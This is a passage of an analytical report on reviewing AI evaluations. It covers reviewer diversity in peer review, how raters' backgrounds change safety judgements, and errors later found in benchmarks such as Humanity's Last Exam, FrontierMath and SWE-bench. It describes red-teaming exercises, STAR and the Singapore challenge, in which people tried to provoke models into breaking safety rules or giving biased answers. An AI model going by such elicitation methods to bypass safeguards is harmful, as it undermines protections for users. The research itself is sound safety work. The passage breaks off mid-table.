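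Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of the question. In one, reviewers of high rank and reputation had the lowest proportion of good reviews and refused most often. In another, at the *BMJ*, reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these factors explained only 2% of the variation in quality. In a third, a reviewer under 40 from a leading institution, known to the editor and unaware of the authors' identity, had an 87% chance of writing a good review, compared with 7% for a reviewer with none of these characteristics. Only 4% of the reviewers had all four.

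A statistics degree barely predicts the quality of a review, yet adding a statistical reviewer improves papers. Both can be true because Callaham and Tercier looked at each review by itself, and a statistician's review of average quality may still contain the one objection nobody else would have made. Ratings of individual reviews can't show this, so an organiser who relied on them alone could end up with a panel of excellent reviewers who all notice the same things.

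Organisers can choose reviewers by testing them on the task instead of relying on credentials. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020) describes an attempt to do this at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers asked inexperienced candidates to write trial reviews of papers that authors had contributed for the purpose, then picked those who wrote strong reviews and guided them through the real process. Because the experiment combined selection with guidance, it can't separate their effects, though the poor record of training elsewhere suggests that selection is more promising. Trial reviews are a practical option for AI evaluations, where few people have a long record as reviewers.

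### Which differences between reviewers matter

The most detailed study of reviewer diversity, *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2024), also uses data from ICML 2020. It covers the conference's 4,991 submissions and 3,637 reviewers. Nearly all the papers had three or four reviewers, who wrote their first reviews without seeing one another's. Goyal and colleagues analysed the assignments the conference had made instead of running an experiment, partly because a large randomised study would be difficult and could raise ethical concerns.

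They looked at pairs of reviewers and classed them as different or alike in five respects:

- *Organisation*: whether they had the same employer or university.
- *Region*: whether they were in the same one of 12 parts of the world, such as South Asia.
- *Seniority*: whether both were above or both below the median h-index of 22. (A researcher with an h-index of 22 has 22 papers with at least 22 citations each.)
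- *Topic*: whether the abstracts of their own past papers covered similar subjects.
- *Publication network*: whether they had written a paper together or shared a co-author.

Coverage is how much of the possible discussion of a paper appears in its two reviews combined. Goyal and colleagues measured it in two ways. First, they trained a language model to label each review sentence by the aspect of the paper it addressed, such as originality, correctness or clarity, and by its type of argument, such as a request or a statement of fact. They counted how many of these aspects and argument types appeared in at least one review. Second, they checked how much of the paper's abstract the reviews touched on, both in wording and in meaning.

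Redundancy is overlap between the reviews, again in wording and in meaning. Another version of the measure gave more weight to overlap between passages on the same aspect of the paper. If both reviewers discuss a paper's experiments but disagree about whether the comparison was fair, their reviews cover the same aspect with little redundancy.

Simply comparing mixed pairs with similar pairs would be misleading, because an interdisciplinary paper tends to attract both varied reviewers and varied comments. Goyal and colleagues therefore compared pairs within the same paper. Suppose reviewers A and B work for different organisations while A and C work for the same one. If y is the coverage or redundancy of a pair of reviews, then

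y(A, B) − y(A, C) = γ + adjustments

where γ is the effect of organisational difference. The paper's own characteristics cancel out, as do A's. The adjustments take account of the other four kinds of difference, of B's and C's individual profiles, and of how well each knew the subject.

| Difference between reviewers | Comparisons | Types of comment covered | Abstract covered | Overlap between reviews |
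|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 387 | No significant effect | More | Less |
| Seniority | 1,127 | More | No significant effect | Less |
| Publication network | 314 | More | No significant effect | Less |
| Organisation | 237 | No significant effect | No significant effect | Less |
| Region | 1,432 | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Most of the effects are very small. All the measures run from 0 to 1, and differences in seniority or publication network raised the coverage of comment types by only 0.006 or 0.007. Differences in topic had much larger effects, raising coverage of the abstract by 0.11 in wording and 0.09 in meaning. But the estimates for topic are also the least certain. In the same analysis, reviewers from different topics appeared to cover fewer types of comment, by 0.13 and 0.10. Neither figure was significant, but both are about as large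 as the gains.

The null result for region is fairly convincing, because it rests on the most comparisons and every estimate is close to zero. The result for organisation is less convincing. Its estimated effect on types of comment was a little over half as large as that of seniority, but it rests on about a fifth as many comparisons, so a small benefit could easily have gone undetected. Reviewers from different organisations did overlap less in their comments. Within the same type of comment, though, only a difference in publication network reduced overlap, which fits the idea that people who work together learn to judge papers in the same way.

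Expertise mattered too, as reviewers who knew the paper's subject better gave more coverage and less redundancy on every measure. An organiser who replaced a specialist with someone from an unrelated field could therefore cancel out the gain from diversity. Goyal and colleagues recommend mixed panels in addition to expert ones. They also checked whether mixed pairs overlapped less only because one reviewer had written a bad review, and found no significant relation between senior committee members' ratings of the reviews and any kind of diversity.

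The bigger problem is that coverage and redundancy have little to do with whether reviewers are right. A reviewer who makes a false objection that nobody else made will increase coverage and reduce redundancy. Someone who only restates the abstract will also do well on one of the measures. In the Larch test, the dollar signs in the answer format would never have appeared in an abstract, so finding them would have added nothing to coverage of the abstract. The study is good evidence that certain kinds of difference between reviewers lead them to write about different things, but it doesn't show that panels with those differences find more faults.

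Geographic diversity may still be useful for other reasons. Goyal and colleagues cite research on bioscience journals in which editors and reviewers tended to favour authors of their own gender and from their own country. A mixed panel might balance out these preferences even if it raised no new points. AAAI, another AI conference, considered geography when assigning reviewers in 2021, mainly to make it harder for groups of reviewers to trade favours. Region also matters more for a test of whether Larch refuses dangerous questions in Korean than for a paper written in English for an international audience.

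The ICML study did not consider gender, ethnicity or age. Goyal and colleagues mention experiments on demographic diversity in other settings. In one, by Sommers, racially mixed juries shared more information. In another, by Levine and colleagues, ethnically mixed markets had smaller price bubbles. Jurors and traders do quite different work from scientific reviewers, so these experiments are weak evidence for any claim about reviewers.

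### How much depends on who happens to be chosen

To judge whether a panel's composition affected its verdict, one needs to know how much verdicts vary between panels of the same kind. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has tested this twice by giving some submissions to two independent committees. In 2021, it did this for 10% of submissions, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of those papers. The figure for 2014 was 25.9%. In both years, about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the review process.

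Disagreement on 23% of papers is compatible with half the accepted list changing. Suppose two committees each accept 25 papers out of 100 and disagree on 23. Each has then accepted 11 or 12 papers that the other rejected, which is nearly half of its 25. If both had chosen their 25 by lottery, they would disagree on 37.5 papers on average, so the actual process is better than chance, but only moderately.

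*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the organisers of the 2014 experiment, attributes the inconsistency to reviewers' subjective judgements. The problem does not seem limited to those two years. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees using nine years of data from ICLR, a similar conference. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement matched the 2021 figure. Beygelzimer and colleagues add that a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary.

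These experiments measure consistency, and a consistent panel can be wrong. Suppose every paper had a correct verdict, and two committees made mistakes independently and equally often. A disagreement rate of 23% would then mean that each was wrong on about 13% of papers. If they also shared some blind spots, they would be wrong more often than that, because shared mistakes don't produce disagreement. Replacing a varied panel with a uniform one might well reduce disagreement simply because the reviewers would share more blind spots.

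A study of how AI evaluations are reviewed would need many panels, or many evaluations, to show that a panel's composition affected its conclusions. If one mixed panel and one uniform panel reached different conclusions about the Larch test, the difference could easily be due to the particular people on them.

### Whether discussion helps

The evidence so far mostly concerns reviewers who work separately. Many panels also talk before they decide, which could help members combine what they know or lead them to follow whoever speaks first. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Fogelholm and colleagues in which panel discussion did not make reviews of medical grant proposals more reliable. Reliability here means agreement between different assessments, so the discussion might still have corrected some errors.

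*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the first speaker influences discussions of papers at ICML 2020. Papers were randomised so that favourable reviewers would tend to open some discussions and unfavourable reviewers would tend to open others. All the reviewers had formed their own opinions beforehand, so the trial applies only to panels whose members do the same. Reviewers might be easier to sway if they first hear about a problem in the meeting, or if the panel's most senior member has just announced that the model is safe.

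Goyal and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Abma-Schouten and colleagues of panels assessing health research proposals. Panels that combined academics with healthcare professionals, patients and policymakers raised a wider range of arguments, and most of the additional arguments concerned the research's relevance and impact for society. The corresponding question for an AI evaluation is whether it tests for the right harm, which patients or their equivalents may be able to help answer without knowing statistics. The study gives less reason to expect them to find mistakes in the analysis.

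### From papers to AI evaluations

The general finding that reviewers miss most major errors probably also holds for AI evaluations, because their methods are newer and less settled than those of the randomised trials the *BMJ* reviewers assessed, which follow established rules that medical researchers know well. The exact figure of 29% does not transfer, because reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on a paper, while a contracted reviewer of an AI evaluation might spend weeks on it.

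Journal reviewers also tend to see only the finished paper. None of these experiments varied reviewers' access, so they don't show whether a developer would improve a review more by adding a reviewer from another discipline or by giving reviewers the logs.

The statistician's contribution looks easier to transfer to AI, where confidence intervals and comparison groups work the same way as in medicine. But reviewers can only improve a paper if its authors act on their comments. Authors who want to be published have a strong reason to do so, while a developer that has already set its launch date may not, and could leave its report unchanged despite the same objections.

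The evidence on independence has an even larger gap. In the ICML study, organisational diversity meant that two reviewers had different employers, whereas in AI evaluation people usually care about whether the reviewer works for the developer or hopes for another contract from it. ICML reviewers did not know whose paper they were reading and were not paid by its authors. The lack of a significant effect on coverage is therefore no reason to think that a panel of company contractors would be as good as an independent one.

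A trial with AI evaluations would be feasible. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML 2026 organisers randomly assigned 1,008 willing reviewers to a conservative policy on using language models and 912 to a permissive one. At least one reviewer from each group assessed each of 940 papers, so the two groups could be compared on the same work. Researchers could similarly assign reviewers of different backgrounds to AI evaluations, though they would have far fewer evaluations than ICML had papers.

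*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers a cheaper method. It takes three human and three AI-written reviews of each of 53 papers and recombines them into panels with different proportions of human and AI reviews. The same approach would work with disciplines. Six virologists and six statisticians, working alone, could each review a version of the Larch report with planted faults. Their reviews could be combined into 15 pairs of virologists, 15 pairs of statisticians and 36 mixed pairs, and researchers could count the real faults and false alarms each pair reported. Because the pairs would overlap, this would still be a study of only twelve people, and researchers would need to repeat it with other reviewers and other evaluations. It would also miss anything that happens when reviewers talk to each other.

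## Studies of how raters' backgrounds change safety judgements

Many safety scores depend on raters deciding whether a model's output is harmful. Others come from an automated judge, a second model that labels the outputs instead. Developers usually train this judge on human labels or check it against them. Either way, a reviewer who accepts the score also accepts the raters' opinions. If people's backgrounds affect what they call harmful, a developer could change a model's score by changing the raters.

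Suppose 70% of the people in one group would call a chatbot's answer harmful, but only 30% of those in another group would. Evaluators often collect three to five ratings per item and go with the majority. With three raters, the probability that the majority says "harmful" is 78% for the first group (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3) and 22% for the second. Adding more raters from the same group widens the gap, which reaches 90% against 10% with nine raters.

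If the raters come equally from both groups, the majority says "harmful" half the time, so a mixed pool doesn't make this verdict any more reliable. People disagree about the answer, and a single label hides that, whoever the raters are. A reviewer who sees only final labels can't distinguish this answer from one that everybody found harmful, so it is worth asking the developer for the individual ratings.

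### Two datasets with many ratings per item

Three to five ratings per item are too few to show whether groups differ, so researchers have built datasets with far more. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For the main set, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and one "yes" was enough to count a conversation as unsafe. A larger set has 990 conversations and 173 raters in India and the United States, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

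Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study of generated images in *Whose View of Safety?*. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups, and kept 637 raters for the main analysis. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

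Even these groups are small and coarse. After Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, they had 21 to 25 people in each of the four ethnic groups and 13 who identified as multiracial. Splitting the groups by age as well would leave some with only a handful of members. Rastogi and colleagues put Middle Eastern raters in the East Asian group and Southeast Asian raters in the South Asian group. All their raters lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had at least some college education, so the "South Asian" ratings are weak evidence of what people in India would think.

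### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters choose the same label, but they would sometimes do so by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) relies on automated labels for about 2.5 million outputs, and one person checked 105 of them. The person and the automated judge chose the same label 68.6% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 28% agreement, so kappa is (0.686 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or about 0.56. With only 105 outputs checked, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 60% to 77%, and a different person might have agreed more or less often.

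Krippendorff's alpha works similarly but allows for more than two raters and for graded scales. The DIVE raters had an overall reliability of only 0.24 on this type of measure. To test whether members of a group agreed with one another more than with outsiders, Rastogi and colleagues divided agreement within the group by agreement between the group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that the group's members share a view to some extent.

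Black raters agreed with one another more than with outsiders (0.26 versus 0.23, a ratio of 1.12 when calculated from unrounded figures). The ratio rose to 1.29 for Black millennials and 1.38 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Of the 41 groups, only these three had ratios that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Narrower groups did not always agree more. East Asian raters aged 44 and over agreed with outsiders more than with one another (a ratio of 0.83). Even among young Black raters, agreement was only 0.33, so knowing that someone belongs to that group wouldn't help much in predicting how they will rate a particular picture.

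The choice of measure also affects which group looks most united. In the smaller DICES set, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on the chance-corrected measure. But White raters ranked highest when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of a group that chose its most popular answer. This may be because a group that calls nearly everything safe will have large majorities, but the chance correction discounts most of that agreement.

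### How large the differences are

The differences between groups in DIVE were much smaller than in the 70-to-30 example. The percentages below are the probability that a rater from the first group gives a higher harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, than a rater from the second. A value of 50% means no difference.

| Groups compared | Harm to self: mean scores | Harm to self: probability | Harm to others: mean scores | Harm to others: probability |
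|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 1.20 and 0.77 | 57% | 1.35 and 1.15 | 53% |
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 55% | 1.33 and 1.24 | 52% |
| Aged 18–27 and aged 44 or over | 0.97 and 0.96 | 50.3% | 1.28 and 1.27 | 50.2% |

All these differences are statistically significant, but with nearly 32,000 responses even a trivial difference would be. The age difference is too small to matter in practice.

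The wording of the question made about as much difference as the choice of raters. Asking about harm to others cut the gap between Black and White raters from 0.43 to 0.20 points. *Just a strange pic* (2025), another paper on image-safety ratings, reports that White raters' average score rose by 0.34 when the question changed from harm to themselves to harm to others, while Black raters' rose by only 0.14. Many White raters apparently recognised that a picture would offend someone else even if it didn't bother them. A developer who can't recruit a varied pool of raters might therefore get part of the benefit by asking about harm to others.

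Small average differences can still change verdicts on borderline items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety tests by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 pictures chosen for possible bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the remaining raters would probably have passed. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, because each picture had only about six ratings from any one ethnic group, so the repeated draws mostly reused the same people's ratings.

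Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, estimated how much of the variation in ratings comes from the rater. They had 100 people each rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and chose mostly borderline prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% once combinations of traits were included. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much here because most of the variation was between prompts.

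People who had experienced more abuse online and heavy users of social media gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings by themselves, though ethnicity and sexual orientation affected how much weight people gave to harm to children. These results fit the earlier suggestion that organisers should ask raters directly about relevant experience when possible.

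### Trained raters and the public

Companies often leave safety judgements to people trained in their safety policies. In the smaller DICES set, an in-house expert's label, which five other experts had verified, differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The experts were usually stricter. In 30% of all conversations, they chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%.

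DIVE seems to support the opposite conclusion. Raters trained in safety policy judged 24% of the pictures unsafe, and two automated classifiers flagged 25% and 34%. All three missed many pictures involving bias that the varied pool had judged unsafe, though the policy raters missed fewer violent or sexually explicit ones. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that current evaluations may overlook some harms that diverse raters are better at identifying.

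This result is partly due to how Rastogi and colleagues chose the pictures. They drew on a public contest in which people submitted images they considered unsafe, and favoured those on which the policy raters and the submitters had disagreed. In 366 of the 1,000 pairs, only the submitter had called the picture unsafe. The original collection had 2,308 unanimous "unsafe" verdicts out of about 5,200, but DIVE has only 55. DIVE is therefore good for studying disagreement, but it can't be used to estimate how often policy raters miss harm in an ordinary test. Rastogi and colleagues also didn't know the policy raters' demographics, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of background.

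Neither dataset shows who was right. An expert may know that a phrase breaks a company rule most people have never heard of, and members of the public may recognise an insult that the rules leave out. A reviewer needs to know whether the score is meant to measure compliance with a policy or harm as people experience it, because each calls for different raters.

### Matching raters to the people targeted

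When an output is about a particular group, a member of that group is a natural choice of rater. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a red-teaming exercise at Google DeepMind, in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models and tried to make it break a safety rule. A program wrote their instructions by randomly combining settings, such as the rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the gender and ethnic group to target. Half the attacks on a group came from its own members.

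Two annotators then judged each conversation, normally both from the targeted group. Weidinger and colleagues also collected ratings from people outside it. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. If every conversation had those same odds, a majority of three members would label a conversation hate speech 50% of the time, and a majority of three outsiders 37%. For stereotypes, members reported violations in 44% of cases and outsiders in 41%, which is not a significant difference.

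The combined result is less clear. Members flagged 45% of all these conversations, but the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Neither number is consistent with the 41% it reports for each rule separately. Only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both members and outsiders, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different conversations.

The annotators' written reasons help explain the difference. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model let a user's offensive remark pass without challenge, and they gave the model more credit for disclaimers. Members and outsiders therefore differed somewhat in what they thought broke the rule, not just in how strict they were.

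Weidinger and colleagues call the members' ratings more sensitive, which assumes that the additional flags were correct. That assumption is plausible, because people who have heard an insult all their lives are likely to recognise it even when it is disguised. Weidinger and colleagues also argue, separately, that affected people's judgement has more legitimacy.

Whether people targeted their own group or someone else's made no significant difference to the success of their attacks. An organiser with a limited recruitment budget should probably spend it on the people who judge the conversations.

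DICES, DIVE and STAR all came mainly from Google or Google DeepMind and have an author in common. This limited institutional diversity is a weakness in the best-known evidence for diverse raters.

### Other countries and languages

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge. It brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and more than 300 people took part online. They tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, in English and in regional languages. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would instead of trying to trick the models.

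Before the event, the experts from each country agreed on the kinds of bias that mattered most there. The Indian experts added caste, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. These additions are perhaps the best argument for involving local experts, because raters can't flag a harm that the test doesn't cover. Local partners also helped set the threshold for "harmful" in each country, and annotators received training on the resulting guide.

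According to IMDA's 2025 report, the half-day event in Singapore produced 1,335 biased answers, 86% of them after a single prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69% of the biased answers. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns that participants' language skills affected the result. The share also depends on how many prompts were written in each language. If 69% of all prompts were in regional languages, equally good safeguards would produce the same figure. Since no panel from outside the region did the same work, the exercise can't show how many of these problems other people would have missed.

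Languages also differ in how well automated judges match human raters. Government institutes that tested models jointly found weak scoring in some languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, reports agreement (kappa) of 0.69 between automated judges and human raters for Hindi and 0.60 for Punjabi. But topic made more difference than language in *IndicSafe*, where kappa ranged from 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. Ambiguity also made a large difference in *BabelSafe* (2026). Ten raters per item, all with the relevant first or primary language, matched the dataset's labels 88% of the time on basic queries but only 73% on responses written to be borderline.

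### Disagreement as noise or as information

Aroyo and colleagues say they can't fully separate sincere differences of opinion from carelessness, bad questions and confusing items. Removing careless raters helps, but it can also remove sincere opinions. Some of the raters they excluded had given every conversation the same label, as would someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, but read that person's answers before deciding whether to exclude them.

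Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. The STAR annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story could break a rule and whether the model was to blame when a user had tricked it. A developer could settle both questions in the rating guide. When two annotators' ratings were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, Weidinger and colleagues showed both annotators' reasons to a third person, who gave a separate rating. All three ratings stayed in the data, so a reviewer could still see the original split.

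*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) argues for replacing human raters with language models that read a detailed definition of each harm. When judging whether a request had criminal but non-violent intent, three people were not unanimous in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. For hate speech, the figures were 23 and 13.5. The paper attributes some of the disagreements between people and models to systematic human error, which seems plausible for a category that depends on reading a long definition carefully.

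But models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and they don't always agree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), kappa between pairs of automated safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, though their average scores over many answers showed broadly the same trends. The choice of judge may therefore matter little when a developer compares two models, but a great deal when a model has to score below a fixed limit. Carro and colleagues add that an automated judge should ideally come from a different family from the model it judges, since it may favour output like its own.

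Asking a model to imitate a varied pool of raters is not yet a good substitute for using one. Rastogi and colleagues told a small Gemma model to rate pictures as, for example, a young Asian woman would. The correlation between its ratings and those of the corresponding group rose from 0.02 without demographic details to 0.23 with them, which is still low. The demographic details may not have caused the improvement, because the researchers also explained in that prompt that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, and left this out of the prompt without demographics.

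### Raters in tests of dangerous capabilities

The studies that recorded raters' backgrounds mostly concern offensive or upsetting content, so their results don't apply directly to the Larch test. The test's multiple-choice questions need no raters. If the developer asked for written protocols instead, someone would have to grade them, but whether a step would work in the laboratory doesn't depend on the grader's age or ethnic group.

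Relevant expertise should matter more. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals judge medical conversations and fact-checkers judge those on public affairs. However, they tested mismatched raters only for hate speech and stereotypes, so STAR doesn't show how much the experts contributed. A developer could measure this by giving the same 50 protocols to virologists and to general biologists, then checking where their grades differ and which grades a laboratory test supports.

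Other judgements in capability tests leave more room for opinion. If a model explains how a known software flaw works, a security engineer might regard the explanation as ordinary teaching, while someone who has lost money to fraud might regard it as help for criminals. They may agree on what the explanation would let a reader do but disagree on whether the model should have given it. As with decisions about acceptable risk, specialists could grade how much help the answer provides, and a wider group could decide how much is too much.

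## What later checks of published benchmarks found, and who found it

Corrections to published benchmarks show what reviewers miss and who eventually notices. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, have answers that somebody can check, whereas there may be no fact that settles who is right when raters disagree about whether an answer is harmful. If a later check finds a wrong answer or a faulty scoring rule, whoever reviewed that item before release missed it.

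This record includes only benchmarks that somebody rechecked. People are more likely to recheck a benchmark that is popular or looks suspicious, and more likely to publish if they find errors, so the error rates below may be higher than is typical. But these benchmarks also had more money and expert attention than most, so obscure ones could easily be worse.

In 2024, Stanford researchers published *BetterBench*, a framework that applies the same 46 criteria to every benchmark, and found large differences in quality among the 24 they assessed. The criteria mostly concern design, documentation and upkeep, so a well-documented benchmark could score well even if its answer key contained many errors. Comparing results from different testers might expose some faults, but few such comparisons are possible. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a reporting template,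 found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs it examined had results from only one party.

### Wrong answers in science and mathematics

*Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in dozens of subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that during the review before release, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

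FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested its agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It then used the agent and independent specialists to check the 321 text-only questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers (95% confidence interval 25% to 33%). *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that the literature supported about half of the answers and that about a fifth depended on interpretation.

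Ríos traces the errors to the organisers' selection of questions that the best models would fail. A model that gives the right answer is marked wrong on any question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models fail all of these and 20% of the rest. Then 50 faulty and 190 sound questions would be selected, and the error rate would rise from 5% to 21%. Questions selected this way therefore need more checking than usual.

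In response, the organisers revised their paper and ran their own check, which gave an error rate of 18% for a health-focused subset. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes them as saying that the figure rises to 25% if one expert's dissent is enough to make a question disputed. Much of the gap between the two checks could therefore come from the counting rule. If each of three experts wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers, at least one will object to 14%, but a majority will object to under 1%. FutureHouse and the organisers also had opposing interests, because FutureHouse's agent lost points whenever the official answer was wrong, while the organisers had a benchmark to defend.

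Mathematicians checked the FrontierMath benchmark more carefully before its release. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that the research group Epoch AI developed the problems with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and Fields medallists. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity, and checked that models could not easily guess the answer. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20.

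Eighteen months later the estimate was far higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The June revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the models' rankings stayed similar.

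If 42% of the problems were already faulty in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight of them. The true share may be higher, because Epoch added problems later and may have counted smaller errors in 2026. Still, the early estimate came from a random sample, so a poor choice of problems doesn't explain why it was low. Perhaps the second reviewers made the same mistakes as the first, for example by accepting a plausible step in the author's solution.

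Epoch's changelog doesn't identify the human reviewers or their fields, so it is unclear whether a broader group of mathematicians helped. Epoch was checking its own benchmark, which OpenAI had funded. OpenAI also owns 300 of the original questions and has seen most of their solutions. Epoch had an obvious reason to report a low error rate, so the 42% rate it reported is more credible.

### Faulty tests of programming skill

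SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. Volunteers on those projects wrote the problem descriptions and the automated tests that check each fix, but they wrote them for colleagues who could ask questions. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the task description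 never mentioned, so a working solution with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but its tests covered three.

OpenAI also found that some of the solutions were in models' training data, which engineers could not have discovered by reading the tasks. It had GPT-5 prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and all three reproduced task details or original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling a parameter that was introduced in a later version of the software.

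Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three of the software projects to review 296 AI-written solutions, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR made this adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had adopted. Some rejections were for style, which an AI agent might easily correct after feedback, but others were for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code.

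METR found little sign of the fault that OpenAI reported. The maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution. But the samples differed, and OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test *could* reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether it *had*. Both findings can be correct, because a model can fail an unfair test with a solution that was wrong anyway. Still, 27 tasks are too few to say how common unfair rejections are.

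OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) explain how Scale AI, a data company, built it to avoid its predecessor's faults. The team took 1,865 tasks from the histories of 41 software projects. People rewrote the descriptions, listed requirements and the names the tests would expect, and removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The team made 731 of the tasks public.

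The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an outsider published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which used Anthropic's Claude to check 100 random tasks. The most common fault was lenient tests. Another task had tests that would fail a correct solution, because the project had programmed "is not one of" to mean the same as "is one of" and the benchmark kept the tests written for that mistake. A commenter who later checked the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and said that a report to the benchmark's maintainers went unanswered.

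OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The engineers were more likely than the agents to notice lenient tests, choosing them as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

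The engineers saw only tasks that a filter had already flagged as suspect. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often engineers object to a sound task and how many faults the filter had missed.

### What share of a benchmark is faulty

The percentages from these checks are not directly comparable, because the checkers chose what to examine in different ways.

| Benchmark | Items examined | Judged faulty | Share of those examined | Share of the whole |
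|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | about 93 | 29% | 3.7% of 2,500 |
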